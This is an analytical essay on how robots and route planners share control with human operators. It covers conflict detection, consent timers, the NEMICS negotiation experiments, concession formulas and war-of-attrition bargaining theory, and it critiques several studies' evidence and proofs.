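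The message cleared up most of the misunderstanding, leaving two real disagreements about how long the battery would last. It also worked by coercion, because an operator cannot identify a target without the picture. A designer who gives a machine this power gives it considerable control in practice, even if the operator keeps the formal right to steer.

### Detecting a conflict

The software has to detect a conflict before it can trigger such a message. The controller that Mercier and colleagues designed keeps a graph of the resources each side is using, such as the steering or the battery. If both sides are using the steering at once, the controller registers a conflict and looks for a new plan that leaves their authority unchanged. If it finds none, it may change which side has priority. For example, it can let the robot take the steering from an operator who has driven too close to an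 obstacle.

That graph doesn't show what the operator has noticed, which Tessier and Dehais estimate from her gaze and pulse. Their score combines how long she looks at the video picture, how many parts of the screen she looks at, how often she moves between them, and her heart rate and its variation. In the two cases they show, the score stayed high for the person who never understood the conflict, and for the person who did, it fell to low about ten seconds after the conflict ended. But both scores had already risen during normal steering, before the battery alarm. The score seems to measure concentration, so the software would still need another sign that the two sides disagreed.

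A designer can also look for possible conflicts before anyone uses the system. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais do this with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the current states and move when an event occurs. One token marks the machine's actual mode, and another marks the mode the person has reason to think it is in. Suppose both tokens start in mode 1 and a later step requires both to be in mode 1. If the machine moves to mode 2 without the person noticing, only one token moves, and the later step can never happen. A computer can search the diagram for such blocked steps.

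One of their cases happened by accident in July 2011. A small unmanned helicopter was flying itself towards its first waypoint when rain began, and the safety pilot took over. While trying to land it, he happened to fly over the waypoint. The software recorded the first leg as complete, but under the crew's procedure that leg was still in progress. When the rain stopped and the safety pilot switched the automation back on, the helicopter headed for the second waypoint, and the crew thought it had failed. The software had correctly registered the safety pilot's action and the crew had lost track, which reversed the problem that worried Kortenkamp and colleagues, where a robot fails to register what the human did.

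Pizziol and colleagues suggest two fixes: let the mode change only when both sides take part, or tell the other side about the change. They consider the second less certain to work because a person may miss or misread the message.

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested the method in a flight simulator. They designed an autopilot, searched its diagram and found three blocked steps. Ten pilots, with 55 to 12,000 hours of flying experience, then encountered all three in one flight.

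| What happened | Pilots who faced it | Noticed | Solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot had to level off, but the autopilot climbed to prevent overspeed | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| A jet stream caused a brief overspeed and the autopilot disconnected | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| The pilot had to descend, but the autopilot levelled off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

During an hour of training, the pilots had practised recovering from these situations and explained the autopilot's logic back to the experimenters. Even so, seven of nine did not notice the unwanted climb, which took them towards another aircraft. They were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. In the third situation, nearly everyone noticed something odd, but most concluded that the autopilot had broken down.

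The diagram identified all three situations as conflicts but could not predict how differently the pilots would cope with them. The experiment can't fully explain the difference either, since every pilot met the situations in the same order and under different workloads. The search may also miss some conflicts.

### Waiting for consent

One way to address mode flipping is to propose a switch in control instead of making it immediately. Owan's robot arm works on holes about a metre inside a narrow space in an aircraft structure. The controller estimates the probability that the arm will miss a hole and hit the surface around it. If this probability exceeds 0.2 while the controller is in charge, the controller proposes handing over to the operator. The operator can also propose to take control or give it up.

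When one side proposes a transfer of control, a timer starts, giving the other side a moment to assess the situation. If that side agrees in time, control transfers. If the timer runs out, a fallback rule applies. Owan states this rule in a general form for two sides with different priority.

| Proposal that gets no consent | Result |
|---|---|
| The higher-priority side wants to take control | It takes control |
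| The higher-priority side wants to give up control | It keeps control |
| The lower-priority side wants to take control | Nothing changes |
| The lower-priority side wants to give up control | It keeps control, perhaps with extra safety measures |

This stops the flipping, because every proposal has a definite result. The last row is a problem, though, when the controller has the lower priority and proposes a handover because it is likely to hit something. If the operator is distracted and doesn't answer, the controller stays in charge. Owan notes that a safety procedure may be necessary in that case.

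Owan ran 300 tests of putting a peg in a hole. In normal conditions, trading control was faster than teleoperation. In poor light, or when the camera picked out something other than the hole, it succeeded more often than the controller working alone. These results support trading control in general, but they are weaker evidence for the timer, since the comparison was with systems in which nobody traded control. Both sides can make proposals on the same terms, but the system still has a leader, because the higher-priority side wins if they disagree when the timer runs out.

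### Bargaining over the mode

Rothfuß, working with the Birmingham laboratory where Chiou developed EMICS, tried a remedy that gives neither side built-in priority. The negotiation-enabled version, NEMICS, uses the same error measure as EMICS. When either side requests a different mode and the other disagrees, they have four seconds to agree on one. The screen shows the mode each side has requested and a bar for the time left. Either side can accept the other's choice at any moment.

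Ten experienced robot operators drove a simulated robot through a search-and-rescue course twice, once with each switcher (EMICS and NEMICS). The course was designed partly to provoke disagreement between the operator and the switcher. In two areas, the operator had to leave the planned route to inspect a victim and three red balls nearby, a task neither switcher had information about. The operator could also see some obstacles there on camera that the robot's laser could not detect. In two other areas, laser noise slowed the robot or the operator had to add three-digit numbers, for 15 seconds each. This gave one side a reason to hand over control and the other little reason to object.

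| Average per drive | EMICS | NEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to destination (s) | 238.4 | 231.4 |
| Collisions | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Conflicts (EMICS) or successful negotiations (NEMICS) | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.7 | 38.8 |

The strongest result is that seven of the ten operators had fewer collisions with NEMICS than with EMICS, and none had more. Rothfuß reports that 12 of the 18 collisions with EMICS happened during conflicts, while only one of the eight with NEMICS happened during negotiations. This fits the idea that people who are fighting for control stop watching for obstacles.

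The evidence that NEMICS saves time is weak. Six people were faster with it, three were slower and one took the same time, and two people account for most of the average gain of seven seconds. Rothfuß reports no significance test, but a standard paired test on the individual times gives a *p*-value of about 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Workload fell for eight people but more than doubled for one.

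The third row of the table compares conflicts, which are series of overrides, with successful negotiations, which are changes of mode that would otherwise have caused a conflict. The two sides therefore disagreed nearly as often with NEMICS, but the disagreements did less damage.

Eight of the ten participants found EMICS more intrusive than NEMICS. Five found NEMICS more intuitive, four chose EMICS and one saw no difference. One warned that an operator with "tunnel vision" might miss a negotiation, much as Mercier's operators missed the battery alarm. Others wanted the robot to recognize that they were looking for the balls, so that they wouldn't have to keep negotiating for the same mode.

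It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from bargaining, because an operator who keeps asking for her mode for four seconds will always get it. NEMICS scores the current mode at 1 minus the error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other mode at a constant 0.8. It concedes sooner when the two scores are close, and always before the deadline if they differ by less than 1. They can never differ by more than 0.8.

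The experiment thus compared a machine that overrides the operator with one that negotiates for up to four seconds and then yields, so either the negotiating or the yielding could explain why there were fewer collisions. A third version that yielded immediately would have helped separate the two effects. At least four participants asked for a similar design, in which they would get control as soon as they requested it but the robot would still have to negotiate.

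## How does a machine designed to concede before a deadline behave?

NEMICS gives way to an operator within four seconds because it uses what Rothfuß calls the adaptive negotiation model. The model borrows from a theory that computer scientists developed for programs that bargain with each other, for instance over prices or flight paths. Such programs usually agree in advance on a "conflict deal", which takes effect if they reach no other agreement by the deadline. A designer can't settle one with a passenger whose wishes nobody knows beforehand, so the model secures an agreement by making the machine lower its demands as the deadline approaches, until it will accept anything.

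### The parts of the model

Each side gives every option a value between 0 and 1, and neither sees the other's values. The machine computes its values as a weighted sum. When choosing a route, for example, it could weight time saved at 0.6 and fuel saved at 0.4. No two options may have the same value, and the values stay fixed during the bargaining. Rothfuß recommends offering no more than about four options, because people can't attend to many more at once.

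The bargaining starts when both sides have named their favourite. Either side can then add another option to its offers at any moment, but it can't withdraw one. So a passenger who taps the wrong road can't take the offer back, and neither can one who offers "straight on" and then notices the van. Rothfuß also tried values that change during the bargaining, but they make it harder to guarantee an agreement.

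Each side accepts any option on the other's list that is worth at least as much to it as its own latest offer. Earlier offers stay on the list, so the machine can accept an offer in second 8 that it rejected in second 2.

What a side offers depends on a falling target:

*u*(*t*) = *u*_max · (1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*e*))

Here *u*_max is the value of the side's favourite option, *t* is the time since the bargaining began, *T* is the deadline and *e* is the concession rate. At each moment the side offers the least valuable option that is still worth at least *u*(*t*). With *e* = 1 the target falls in a straight line. With *e* below 1 it stays high and drops near the deadline, and with *e* above 1 it drops early. Solving for *t* gives the moment at which a side offers an option of value *u*:

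*t* = *T* · (1 − *u*/*u*_max)^*e*

The formula does not depend on the other side's behaviour. Negotiation theory also has strategies that respond to the partner, such as tit-for-tat, in which a side concedes only when the other does. Rothfuß avoids them because two such partners can wait for each other forever.

The machine doesn't explain its offers either. If the planner has data on a queue, the passenger learns of it only from how long the planner keeps proposing its preferred road. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, want the machine to present its information in this condensed form because the full data might overload the person. But a long wait could mean either that the other road is very slow or just that the manufacturer chose a low concession rate.

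### Four options in 12 seconds

Suppose a person and a machine have 12 seconds to agree on one of four options, and the machine's concession rate is 1. The values here run up to 7 instead of 1, which doesn't affect the timing.

| Option | Value to the person | Value to the machine | When the machine offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 10.3 s |
| B | 5 | 3 | 6.9 s |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3.4 s |
| D | 1 | 7 | At the start |

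The machine's target falls from 7 to 5 after 12 × 2/7 = 3.4 seconds, and the machine then adds C to its offers. It adds B at 6.9 seconds and A at 10.3 seconds. A person who chooses A at the start and does nothing more therefore gets her best option, which is the machine's worst, 1.7 seconds before the deadline.

She gets less if she concedes. If she follows the same formula with a rate of 2, she adds B after one second and is ready to add C after 3.9 seconds. The machine has already offered C by then, so they agree on it and she gets 3. With a rate of 0.5, she adds B at 6.4 seconds, the machine reaches B half a second later, and she gets 5. To get A, she has to hold out for 10.3 seconds, which requires a rate below about 0.12.

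The machine keeps to the same timetable in all these cases. A passenger can end the disagreement sooner by conceding, which may suit her if she wants to get back to her book, but conceding can't get her a better option than waiting would.

A designer can make the machine tougher by lowering its rate, but this only delays the result.

| Machine's concession rate | Offers C | Offers B | Offers A |
|---|---|---|---|
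| 0.2 | 9.3 s | 10.7 s | 11.6 s |
| 0.5 | 6.4 s | 9.1 s | 11.1 s |
| 1 | 3.4 s | 6.9 s | 10.3 s |
| 2 | 1.0 s | 3.9 s | 8.8 s |

Even at 0.2, the person waits less than a second and a half longer for A than she would at 1. So although neither side's choice has priority, a person willing to wait effectively has control. Rothfuß acknowledges that the model gives the human higher authority in the end if the two can't agree before the deadline, and that people could presumably take advantage of this.

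### Why the two sides always agree

Rothfuß proves that two sides who both follow the model will agree by the deadline, provided that no two of their offers after the opening ones come at the same moment. Each side's target reaches zero at the deadline, so by then each has offered every option it values above zero. Since no two options have the same value, each side has at most one option left to offer, worth exactly zero. If both sides were still holding one back, both would offer it at the deadline, which the condition rules out. So at least one side has already offered everything, including whatever the other side is asking for, and the two agree.

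The four-option example violates this condition if the person also concedes at a rate of 1. Her values mirror the machine's, so both sides move at 3.4 seconds and again at 6.9. On the second move she accepts C at the same moment the machine accepts B, and the model doesn't determine which agreement counts. She would get 5 if she moved a tenth of a second later, but only 3 if she moved a tenth of a second earlier.

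A computer checks its target at intervals, so two offers can fall within one interval even though a person and a computer will rarely act at exactly the same instant. A real system therefore needs a rule for ordering the offers.

A more serious problem is that a real passenger need not follow the formula and may never concede. Because the designer controls only the machine, Rothfuß suggests giving even the machine's least favoured option a value above zero for the machine. Its target then falls to that value before the deadline, so it accepts whatever the person has asked for. He adds that this also fits the legal requirements of the time.

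Small choices in the settings can prevent the machine from conceding before the deadline. In Rothfuß's driving simulator, the machine's least favoured road had a value of exactly zero, so the formula has the machine offer it only at the deadline. If a passenger insisted on that road, the outcome would depend on what the system did at that instant.

The guarantee also requires the person to have asked for something, so it doesn't apply while the passenger is reading and hasn't chosen a road. In the simulator, the formula counted time from the person's first choice to the deadline, so a later choice made the machine concede sooner after it. A machine that would concede after 10.3 seconds when the passenger chooses 12 seconds before the deadline would concede after 1.7 seconds if she first taps "left" two seconds before it.

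### Learning how the person concedes

The full model also lets the machine estimate the person's concession rate and adjust its own. It does this by Bayesian learning, which starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts probability towards those that fit the observations. Each hypothesis combines a concession rate with a set of weights for the person's values. After an observation, the machine updates each hypothesis *h* as follows:

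new probability of *h* = (old probability of *h*) × (probability of the observation if *h* is true) ÷ (the sum of these products over all hypotheses)

In Rothfuß's version, the probability of the observation is 1 if *h* predicts the person's current offer exactly, and 0 otherwise. The simulator used six concession rates (0.1 to 1.1 in steps of 0.2) and six weights, which makes 36 hypotheses.

In another version of the four-option example, the machine knows the person's values and is unsure only about her rate. The six possible rates predict that she will add B at 10.6, 8.2, 6.4, 5.0, 3.9 and 3.0 seconds. If she is still offering only A after 7 seconds, the machine can rule out the four higher rates. The remaining two, 0.1 and 0.3, are equally likely, so its estimate is their average, 0.2. If she then adds B at 8.5 seconds, only 0.3 remains. The machine can therefore learn about her rate when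 she doesn't add an option as well as when she does.

This method is quick but brittle. If the person changes her style, the machine may have already eliminated her true rate. Rothfuß therefore has the machine redistribute about 10% of the probability so that every hypothesis remains possible. That doesn't help if she does something that none of them predicts, such as adding C after two seconds. Every product is then zero, and the formula divides by zero. A rule that gave partial credit to hypotheses whose predictions were close would avoid this, but it would take longer to settle on an estimate.

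### Adapting to the person

Once it has an estimate, the machine can compute how a round would end for each concession rate it might use itself. It scores each rate by

(value of the predicted outcome) × *β*^(time until agreement)

where *β*, a number above 0 and up to 1, determines how much a delay counts against the result. The machine picks the rate with the best score and, if several tie, the most yielding of them. Rothfuß wanted it to be "just relentless enough". It then moves only part of the way towards that rate, depending on how certain the estimate is. With the simulator's settings, it moves half way if the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, and it stays where it is if the standard deviation is 0.2 or more.

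In the simulator, the machine could choose rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The next table applies this range to the four-option example and shows the predicted outcome for two slightly different people.

| Machine's rate | If the person's rate is 0.2 | If the person's rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | C at 10.7 s | Offers coincide |
| 0.2 | Offers coincide | B at 10.7 s |
| 0.3 | B at 10.1 s | B at 10.6 s |
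| 0.4 | B at 9.6 s | B at 10.6 s |
| 0.5 | B at 9.3 s | B at 10.6 s |

The machine gets 5 from C and 3 from B. Against the first person, it can get C by outlasting her. With *β* = 0.5 and time measured as a share of the 12 seconds, C scores 2.7 and B scores at most 1.7, so the machine moves towards a rate of 0.1. Against the second person, it can't get C this way. Every rate from 0.3 upwards leads to B at the same moment, so the machine moves towards the most yielding of these rates, 0.5.

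The machine thus becomes tougher with people who give way and softer with people who don't, so someone who expects to bargain with it many times has a reason to be stubborn in the early rounds. Rothfuß advises adapting slowly, for example between rounds, because neither side could estimate the other if both kept changing.

Rothfuß and colleagues show that such a machine can also hold out, using a simulation of a car that can turn left, go straight on or turn right. For the machine, these options are worth 0.21, 0.57 and 1, based only on the time to the destination. For the simulated person, they are worth 0.8, 1 and 0.2, based only on the delay at the junction. With both concession rates at 1, the machine offered "straight on" 43% of the way to the deadline, and the person got her favourite. When the machine was free to adapt, it lowered its concession rate during the round, and the person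 accepted the right turn. Her result fell from 1 to 0.2, while the machine's rose from 0.57 to 1.

If the simulated person had waited, she would still have got her road, because a low rate only delays the machine's concession. The machine's apparent toughness therefore sways only people who don't know how it works.

Programs built for negotiation contests can refuse to concede because they don't have to reach an agreement. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes one that also estimates how its opponent concedes. Near the end of a round, it lowers the least value it will accept from 0.5 to 0.3 if the opponent tends to concede late. It doesn't do this for an opponent who never concedes, because a failed deal hurts that opponent more in the tournament. A route planner can't credibly refuse, since the car will reach the junction whether or not there is a deal.

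### How people concede

In early summer 2020, Rothfuß tested whether people concede as the formula describes. He had planned to have two people bargain with each other, but pandemic rules prevented this, so 27 people received a program by email and played alone against a scripted machine. The screen showed four buttons, each with its value to the player, and a shrinking bar for the time left. Each round lasted 12 seconds because he allowed three seconds per option, a figure he took from reaction times in driving. Players scored points only if they and the machine agreed in time.

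After practising, the participants played 24 rounds that counted. They then played 24 more in which they could double-click or triple-click to signal that a choice was important, for a deduction of one or two points. Rothfuß excluded three people who had not tried to get the highest score, which left 24 participants.

Some rounds used the values of the four-option example, but the machine's target fell from 7 to 1 instead of to 0. It therefore added C at 4 seconds and B at 8, while A was not due until 12 seconds, when the round was over. Anyone who held out for A until the end scored nothing, and the best a player could do was take B after 8 seconds. In six of the 24 rounds, the machine stuck to a single option so that players wouldn't assume it had to give way.

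Most players made their first choice within two seconds, but they differed widely after that. At least five made their second choice only in the last second. Rothfuß concludes that the design did not get everyone to weigh up the values, and he recommends starting the clock with the person's first choice. But waiting was sensible, because players lost no points by it and the machine's offers could only get better. In a round with the values above, a player who clicked on B after 11.5 seconds got the maximum score.

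Rothfuß tested the formula on the rounds in which a player had made at least three offers, including the first. Of the 576 rounds in the first part, 62 met this condition, and they came from 16 people. The best-fitting concession rates ranged from almost 0 to 0.9 and averaged 0.2, so these players conceded late. The largest timing error in a round averaged 0.4 seconds, although the worst was 7.3 seconds. He considers most of the errors small enough to be noise from human reaction times.

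This supports the formula only weakly. With four options a player can concede at most three times, so each curve had to match only two or three points. The selection also left out every round in which a player conceded only once, and those rounds include most of the last-second play. Rothfuß nevertheless proposes 0.2 as a machine's starting rate, so that people will find its behaviour human-like. A person with that rate would settle for B in the four-option example, even though the machine would have given her A about a second later.

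Learning a person's rate over several rounds makes sense only if the rate is fairly stable. Changing the players' values made no significant difference in the rate for 19 of 23 people, and changing the machine's behaviour made none for 18 of 22. But each test compared at most nine rounds per person, which is enough to detect only a large change.

The stakes were also small because nobody was paid, and most of the players were engineers, research staff or students. Since the machine followed a script, the study can't show how people concede to a partner who adapts to them, or to another person. More broadly, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), a paper on language models that negotiate, says research on human bargaining has consistently found that deadlines affect when people concede.

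Rothfuß's rival model, the war of attrition, fitted the same 62 rounds about equally well. In that model, each side holds out until the cost of waiting longer would exceed the expected gain. The largest error again averaged 0.4 seconds, but this model has two adjustable numbers to match two or three points. When he fitted one cost curve to each person's rounds, the average error rose to 3.6 seconds, and with a single curve for everybody it was 4.4 seconds. He reports no such test for the concession formula, so it is unclear whether either model can predict a person's next round, as an adaptive machine must.

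## How does a machine designed to hold out behave?

In the war of attrition, two sides wait, the delay harms both, and the first to quit loses. A machine built on this model doesn't lower its demands to zero by a set time, as one built on the concession model does. It can therefore outlast a fairly patient passenger, but it may still be holding out when the car reaches the junction.

### Animals that wait

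The model comes from biology. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) describes contests in which two animals display at each other without fighting, and the one that continues longer gets the territory or the food. The prize has the same value *v* to both, and the time until the loser leaves counts as a loss for both.

No fixed waiting time is stable in such a population. If all the animals waited equally long, one that waited slightly longer would win every contest. If the usual wait used up more than half the value of the prize, an animal that left at once would do better. The stable solution is for waiting times to vary at random, with short waits the most common and the average wait long enough to use up *v*. An animal then gains nothing on average by entering a contest, because its losses from waiting equal its winnings.

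Maynard Smith also asked whether an animal should reveal how long it will continue. If false signals were possible, every animal would signal that it would go on for ever. If an animal truthfully signalled a short wait, its opponent could outlast it. He cites a study of Siamese fighting fish in which eventual winners and losers did not behave consistently differently until close to the end. By the same logic, if a route planner displayed how soon it would give way, the passenger would know how long to wait.

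### Working out when to quit

In Rothfuß's version, the two sides can have different amounts at stake, and each knows only its own. With two options, the quitting time depends on three things:

- The utility difference *d* is what a side loses by conceding. If "left" is worth 7 to the passenger and "straight on" is worth 4, her *d* is 3.
- The disagreement cost *c*(*t*) is what each side has lost after *t* seconds without agreement. It starts at zero and always rises, and it is the same for both sides.
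- The belief about the other side's difference is a probability distribution. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the difference is *x* or less, and *f*(*x*) is the density at *x*.

Suppose both sides use the same rule, under which a side with more at stake waits longer. The rule follows from comparing the gain from waiting a moment longer with the cost:

1. When a side with difference *x* is about to quit, it knows that the other side's difference is greater than *x*, because otherwise the other side would have quit already.
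2. In the next moment, an opponent with a difference between *x* and *x* + *s* will quit, where *s* is very small. Given that the opponent is still there, the probability of this is *s*·*f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)).
3. If the opponent quits, the side gains *x*. Its expected gain from waiting is therefore *x*·*s*·*f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)).
4. The cost of waiting is the rise in *c* during that moment. The side should quit when this cost equals the expected gain.

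Adding up these small steps from 0 to *d* gives the quitting time *τ*:

*c*(*τ*) = ∫₀^*d* *x*·*f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x*

For an example with invented figures, let the belief be a Rayleigh distribution with scale 2. This is a lopsided hump that starts at zero and has an average of about 2.5. For this distribution, *f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)) is simply *x*/4, so the integral is *d*³/12. If the disagreement cost is *t*²/10, then

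*τ* = √(10·*d*³/12)

A side with *d* = 3 gives way after 4.7 seconds and a side with *d* = 4 after 7.3 seconds. If the passenger would lose 3 and the planner 4, the passenger gives way first and the car goes straight on. At 4.7 seconds, she would lose about 0.095 by waiting another tenth of a second. The chance that the planner gives way in that time is about 3.2%, so her expected gain from waiting is 3 × 0.032, also about 0.095.

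A side can lose more than it had at stake. By 7.3 seconds the loss from holding out has reached 5.3, so a side with *d* = 4 that quits then would have done better to concede at the start. But this outcome could not be predicted at the start, and a side with *d* = 4 gains 1.6 on average compared with conceding at once, because most opponents quit early.

In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) use the same integral for crises between states. In their model, the longer both sides wait, the greater the risk of a disaster that leaves them with nothing. They find that higher stakes make a peaceful end less likely, because both sides hold out longer. If two similar sides learn more accurately what is at stake for them, a peaceful end becomes more likely. Some sides discover that they have little at stake and quit early, and this outweighs the extra persistence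 of the others because one concession is enough to end the crisis. But when the sides differ to begin with, better information for only one of them can make disaster more likely.

This result suggests that a planner should calculate its own stake carefully, but it applies only when each side's stake is independent of what the other knows. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about other cases, such as the junction. If the planner holds out because of a queue, its persistence is evidence that the passenger's preferred road is slow, so she should care less about taking it. Rothfuß's formula treats persistence only as a sign of how much the other side has at stake. This is a serious omission, since his main argument for equal authority is that it lets both sides' information influence the decision.

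### More than two options

When there are more than two options, Rothfuß divides the contest into stages. A stage ends when one side offers a new option, and the contest ends when both have offered the same one. With four options, there are at most three stages.

The side that gives way loses the stage. It learns that the winner's difference is greater than its own, so it removes the smaller values from its belief. The winner may be able to work out the loser's difference from the time at which the loser gave way. This doesn't help it, because Rothfuß assumes that the loser's next difference is unrelated to the last one. The winner therefore keeps its original quitting time, while the loser calculates a new one, *T*, from

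*c*(*T*) = *c*(now) + ∫₀^*d* *x*·*f*(*S* + *x*)/(1 − *F*(*S* + *x*)) d*x*

Here *d* is what the loser would give up next, and *S* is what it has given up so far in its current run of losses.

The next example keeps the same cost and belief but has four options.

| Option | Value to the person | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 7 |

The person starts with A and the machine with D. The machine would lose 2 by moving to C, and the person would lose 3 by moving to B, so the machine gives way first and adds C at 2.6 seconds. It would lose 4 by moving from C to B, and under the formula it would now hold out until 10 seconds. The person keeps to her plan and adds B at 4.7 seconds. Her new quitting time is 6.6 seconds, when she adds C and they agree. She gets an option worth 2 but loses 4.4 to the disagreement, so she would have been better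 off accepting D at the start.

The formula also assumes that each stage is the last one. After 2.6 seconds, the machine waits as if the person's next concession would settle the dispute in favour of C, but she offers B and the dispute continues. Rothfuß makes this assumption because people seem to look only a short way ahead in such situations, and because a calculation covering every possible future became almost unmanageable with more than three options.

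Even if each stage were the last, the loser's formula would be wrong in this example. A person who has just won a stage keeps her original plan, so if her difference is 4 she quits at 7.3 seconds. After that, the machine is waiting for opponents who have more at stake than it does, and they quit too rarely to justify the wait. Just before 10 seconds, the machine loses about 2 by waiting another second and gains only about 1.6 in expectation. It should therefore have quit at 7.3 seconds. The derivation wrongly assumes that the loser quits at the same moment as a winner whose difference is *S* + *d*, but the two formulas give different times.

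### One equilibrium or many

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Rothfuß claims that the staged game has exactly one, and he counts this as a practical advantage because it leaves no doubt about which equilibrium to aim for. The example above casts doubt on whether the staged strategies are in equilibrium after the first stage. His argument for uniqueness also has a separate weakness, even with only two options. He argues that there is only one equilibrium because the formula gives a definite quitting time for every difference, but the formula assumes that both sides use the same rule, and they might use different ones.

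Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, proved that the game has a continuous range of equilibria in which one side is more aggressive than the other, even when both sides draw their stakes from the same distribution. A side that expects its opponent to hold out for a long time does better by quitting early, and the opponent, expecting this, does better by holding out.

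*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that the form of this range depends on how common very small stakes are. For some beliefs, such as a uniform distribution starting at zero, nobody with anything at stake quits at once, but one side may be systematically tougher. For others, including the Rayleigh distribution, some members of the yielding side quit immediately, and the theory doesn't determine how many. Applying the paper's equations to the two-option example gives the following equilibria, among many others.

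| Yielding side quits at once if its difference is below | Share of the yielding side that quits at once | Yielding side with *d* = 3 quits after | Tougher side with *d* = 3 quits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both sides alike) | 0% | 4.7 s | 4.7 s |
| 1 | 12% | 3.4 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 | 39% | 1.8 s | 6.7 s |
| 4 | 86% | 0 s | 8.2 s |

The costs and stakes are the same in every row, and only the expectations differ. Rothfuß assumes that a side with anything to lose waits for some time. With a Rayleigh belief, that assumption excludes every row except the first. The two-option game then has a single equilibrium, but only because the assumption rules out the others.

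Any difference that both sides can see may settle which of them yields. Maynard Smith showed this for his original game and illustrated it with an experiment on hamadryas baboons. A male watched another male spend 15 minutes with an unfamiliar female, and then did not challenge him for her. When the experimenter reversed the males' roles with a second female, the male who was there first again kept her. Being first was unrelated to which male would have won a fight. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that the same mechanism could explain pecking orders, though they expect occasional serious challenges from lower-ranked members.

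It is always clear which side is the machine, so a habit can form in which one side regularly yields to the other. If passengers expected planners to hold out, their best response would often be to yield at once, and the planners would have effective control despite equal authority. A habit of planners yielding to passengers would be just as stable. A formula that assumes passengers and planners behave identically can't predict which habit a group of users will develop.

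In the most extreme equilibrium, one side quits at once because it expects the other never to quit. Nalebuff and Riley consider this equilibrium less convincing. If the side expected to quit resisted instead, the other would no longer want to carry out its threat to hold out for ever, because its losses would exceed the value of any prize. The threat would be more credible if the side making it could not give way.

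### Commitment and obstinate opponents

The economist Thomas Schelling made this inability to back down the centre of his theory of bargaining in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls the idea that a bargainer can constrain an opponent by giving up the freedom to retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridges behind it. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) builds a model on the same idea, in which a side's commitment comes from the cost of backing down from its demands.

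A manufacturer can commit a machine to holding out more easily than a person can commit herself, because the manufacturer can leave out the code for conceding. This can influence the passenger only if she knows about it and is free to yield. If she has also committed herself, perhaps by promising to collect a friend on the left-hand road, neither side can give way. The effect of the planner's commitment also depends on what the car does if it reaches the fork with no road selected.

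Nalebuff and Riley found that even a small chance that the other side is unable to concede leaves the contest with only one equilibrium. Opponents who can concede all do so by some latest time, since anyone who remains after that must be unable to concede and is not worth waiting for. This time has to be the same for both sides, which rules out the other equilibria. If the two sides are equally likely to be unable to concede and are otherwise alike, the remaining equilibrium is the symmetric one. Sorokin and Winter use this argument to justify the formula they share with Rothfuß.

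Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero state that the remedy works only if what a side can have at stake has an upper limit, which the Rayleigh distribution lacks. However, they conclude in a note in their proof that it also works without a limit. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) lists other ways to obtain a single equilibrium, most of which also alter the original game slightly. For example, Myatt's *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (2005) adds a time limit that can be arbitrarily distant.

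A side does better when people think it is more likely to be obstinate. Suppose everyone knows that one machine in ten and one person in a hundred never give way. With the same Rayleigh belief about all the others, Nalebuff and Riley's method predicts that an ordinary person gives way at once if her difference is below about 2.1, which is the case for about four people in ten. Ordinary machines benefit too, because a passenger can't at first tell them from the obstinate ones. A manufacturer could therefore give its whole fleet an advantage by making a few machines that never yield.

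*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) extends this idea to bargaining over how to divide something. Some bargainers are obstinate and insist on a fixed demand. The others have a reason to imitate them, so each picks an obstinate demand to copy, then either holds to it or concedes. Once both sides have taken a position, the details of the procedure make no difference as long as each can make offers often. The outcome depends on how patient each side is and how likely it is to be obstinate.

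As the chance of obstinacy falls to zero, so does the delay. If there is also a wide enough variety of obstinate types, *Bargaining and reputation* (2000) finds that each side's share of the gains is inversely proportional to its impatience. A side that discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets half as much. A machine's designer chooses its impatience, and so could claim most of the gains among bargainers of this kind by setting it low.

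*Reputational bargaining* describes an earlier result by the economist Roger Myerson for bargaining in which only one side might be obstinate. If both sides are patient, that side can expect to get almost all of what it would demand if it really were obstinate, even if waiting hurts it more than the other side.

People in laboratory experiments behave partly as this theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model and found that participants imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced. They also found that some people gave in with their first demand. An obstinate machine could presumably take advantage of such people without waiting.

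### Why agreement is not guaranteed

A machine that follows the war-of-attrition formula always has a finite quitting time, so it will eventually yield to a passenger who never does. But that time can exceed the 12 seconds. With a cost of *t*²/10, a side with *d* = 6 would wait 13.4 seconds. A designer can encourage earlier agreement with a soft deadline, a steep rise in the disagreement cost that makes holding out no longer worthwhile. The next table compares three cost curves for the same Rayleigh belief. The last curve stays close to zero for several seconds and then climbs steeply.

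| | Cost *t*²/100 | Cost *t*²/10 | Cost (*t*/10)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting time for *d* = 1 | 2.9 s | 0.9 s | 7.8 s |
| Quitting time for *d* = 2 | 8.2 s | 2.6 s | 9.6 s |
| Quitting time for *d* = 4 | 23.1 s | 7.3 s | 11.8 s |
| Quitting time for *d* = 6 | 42.4 s | 13.4 s | 13.4 s |
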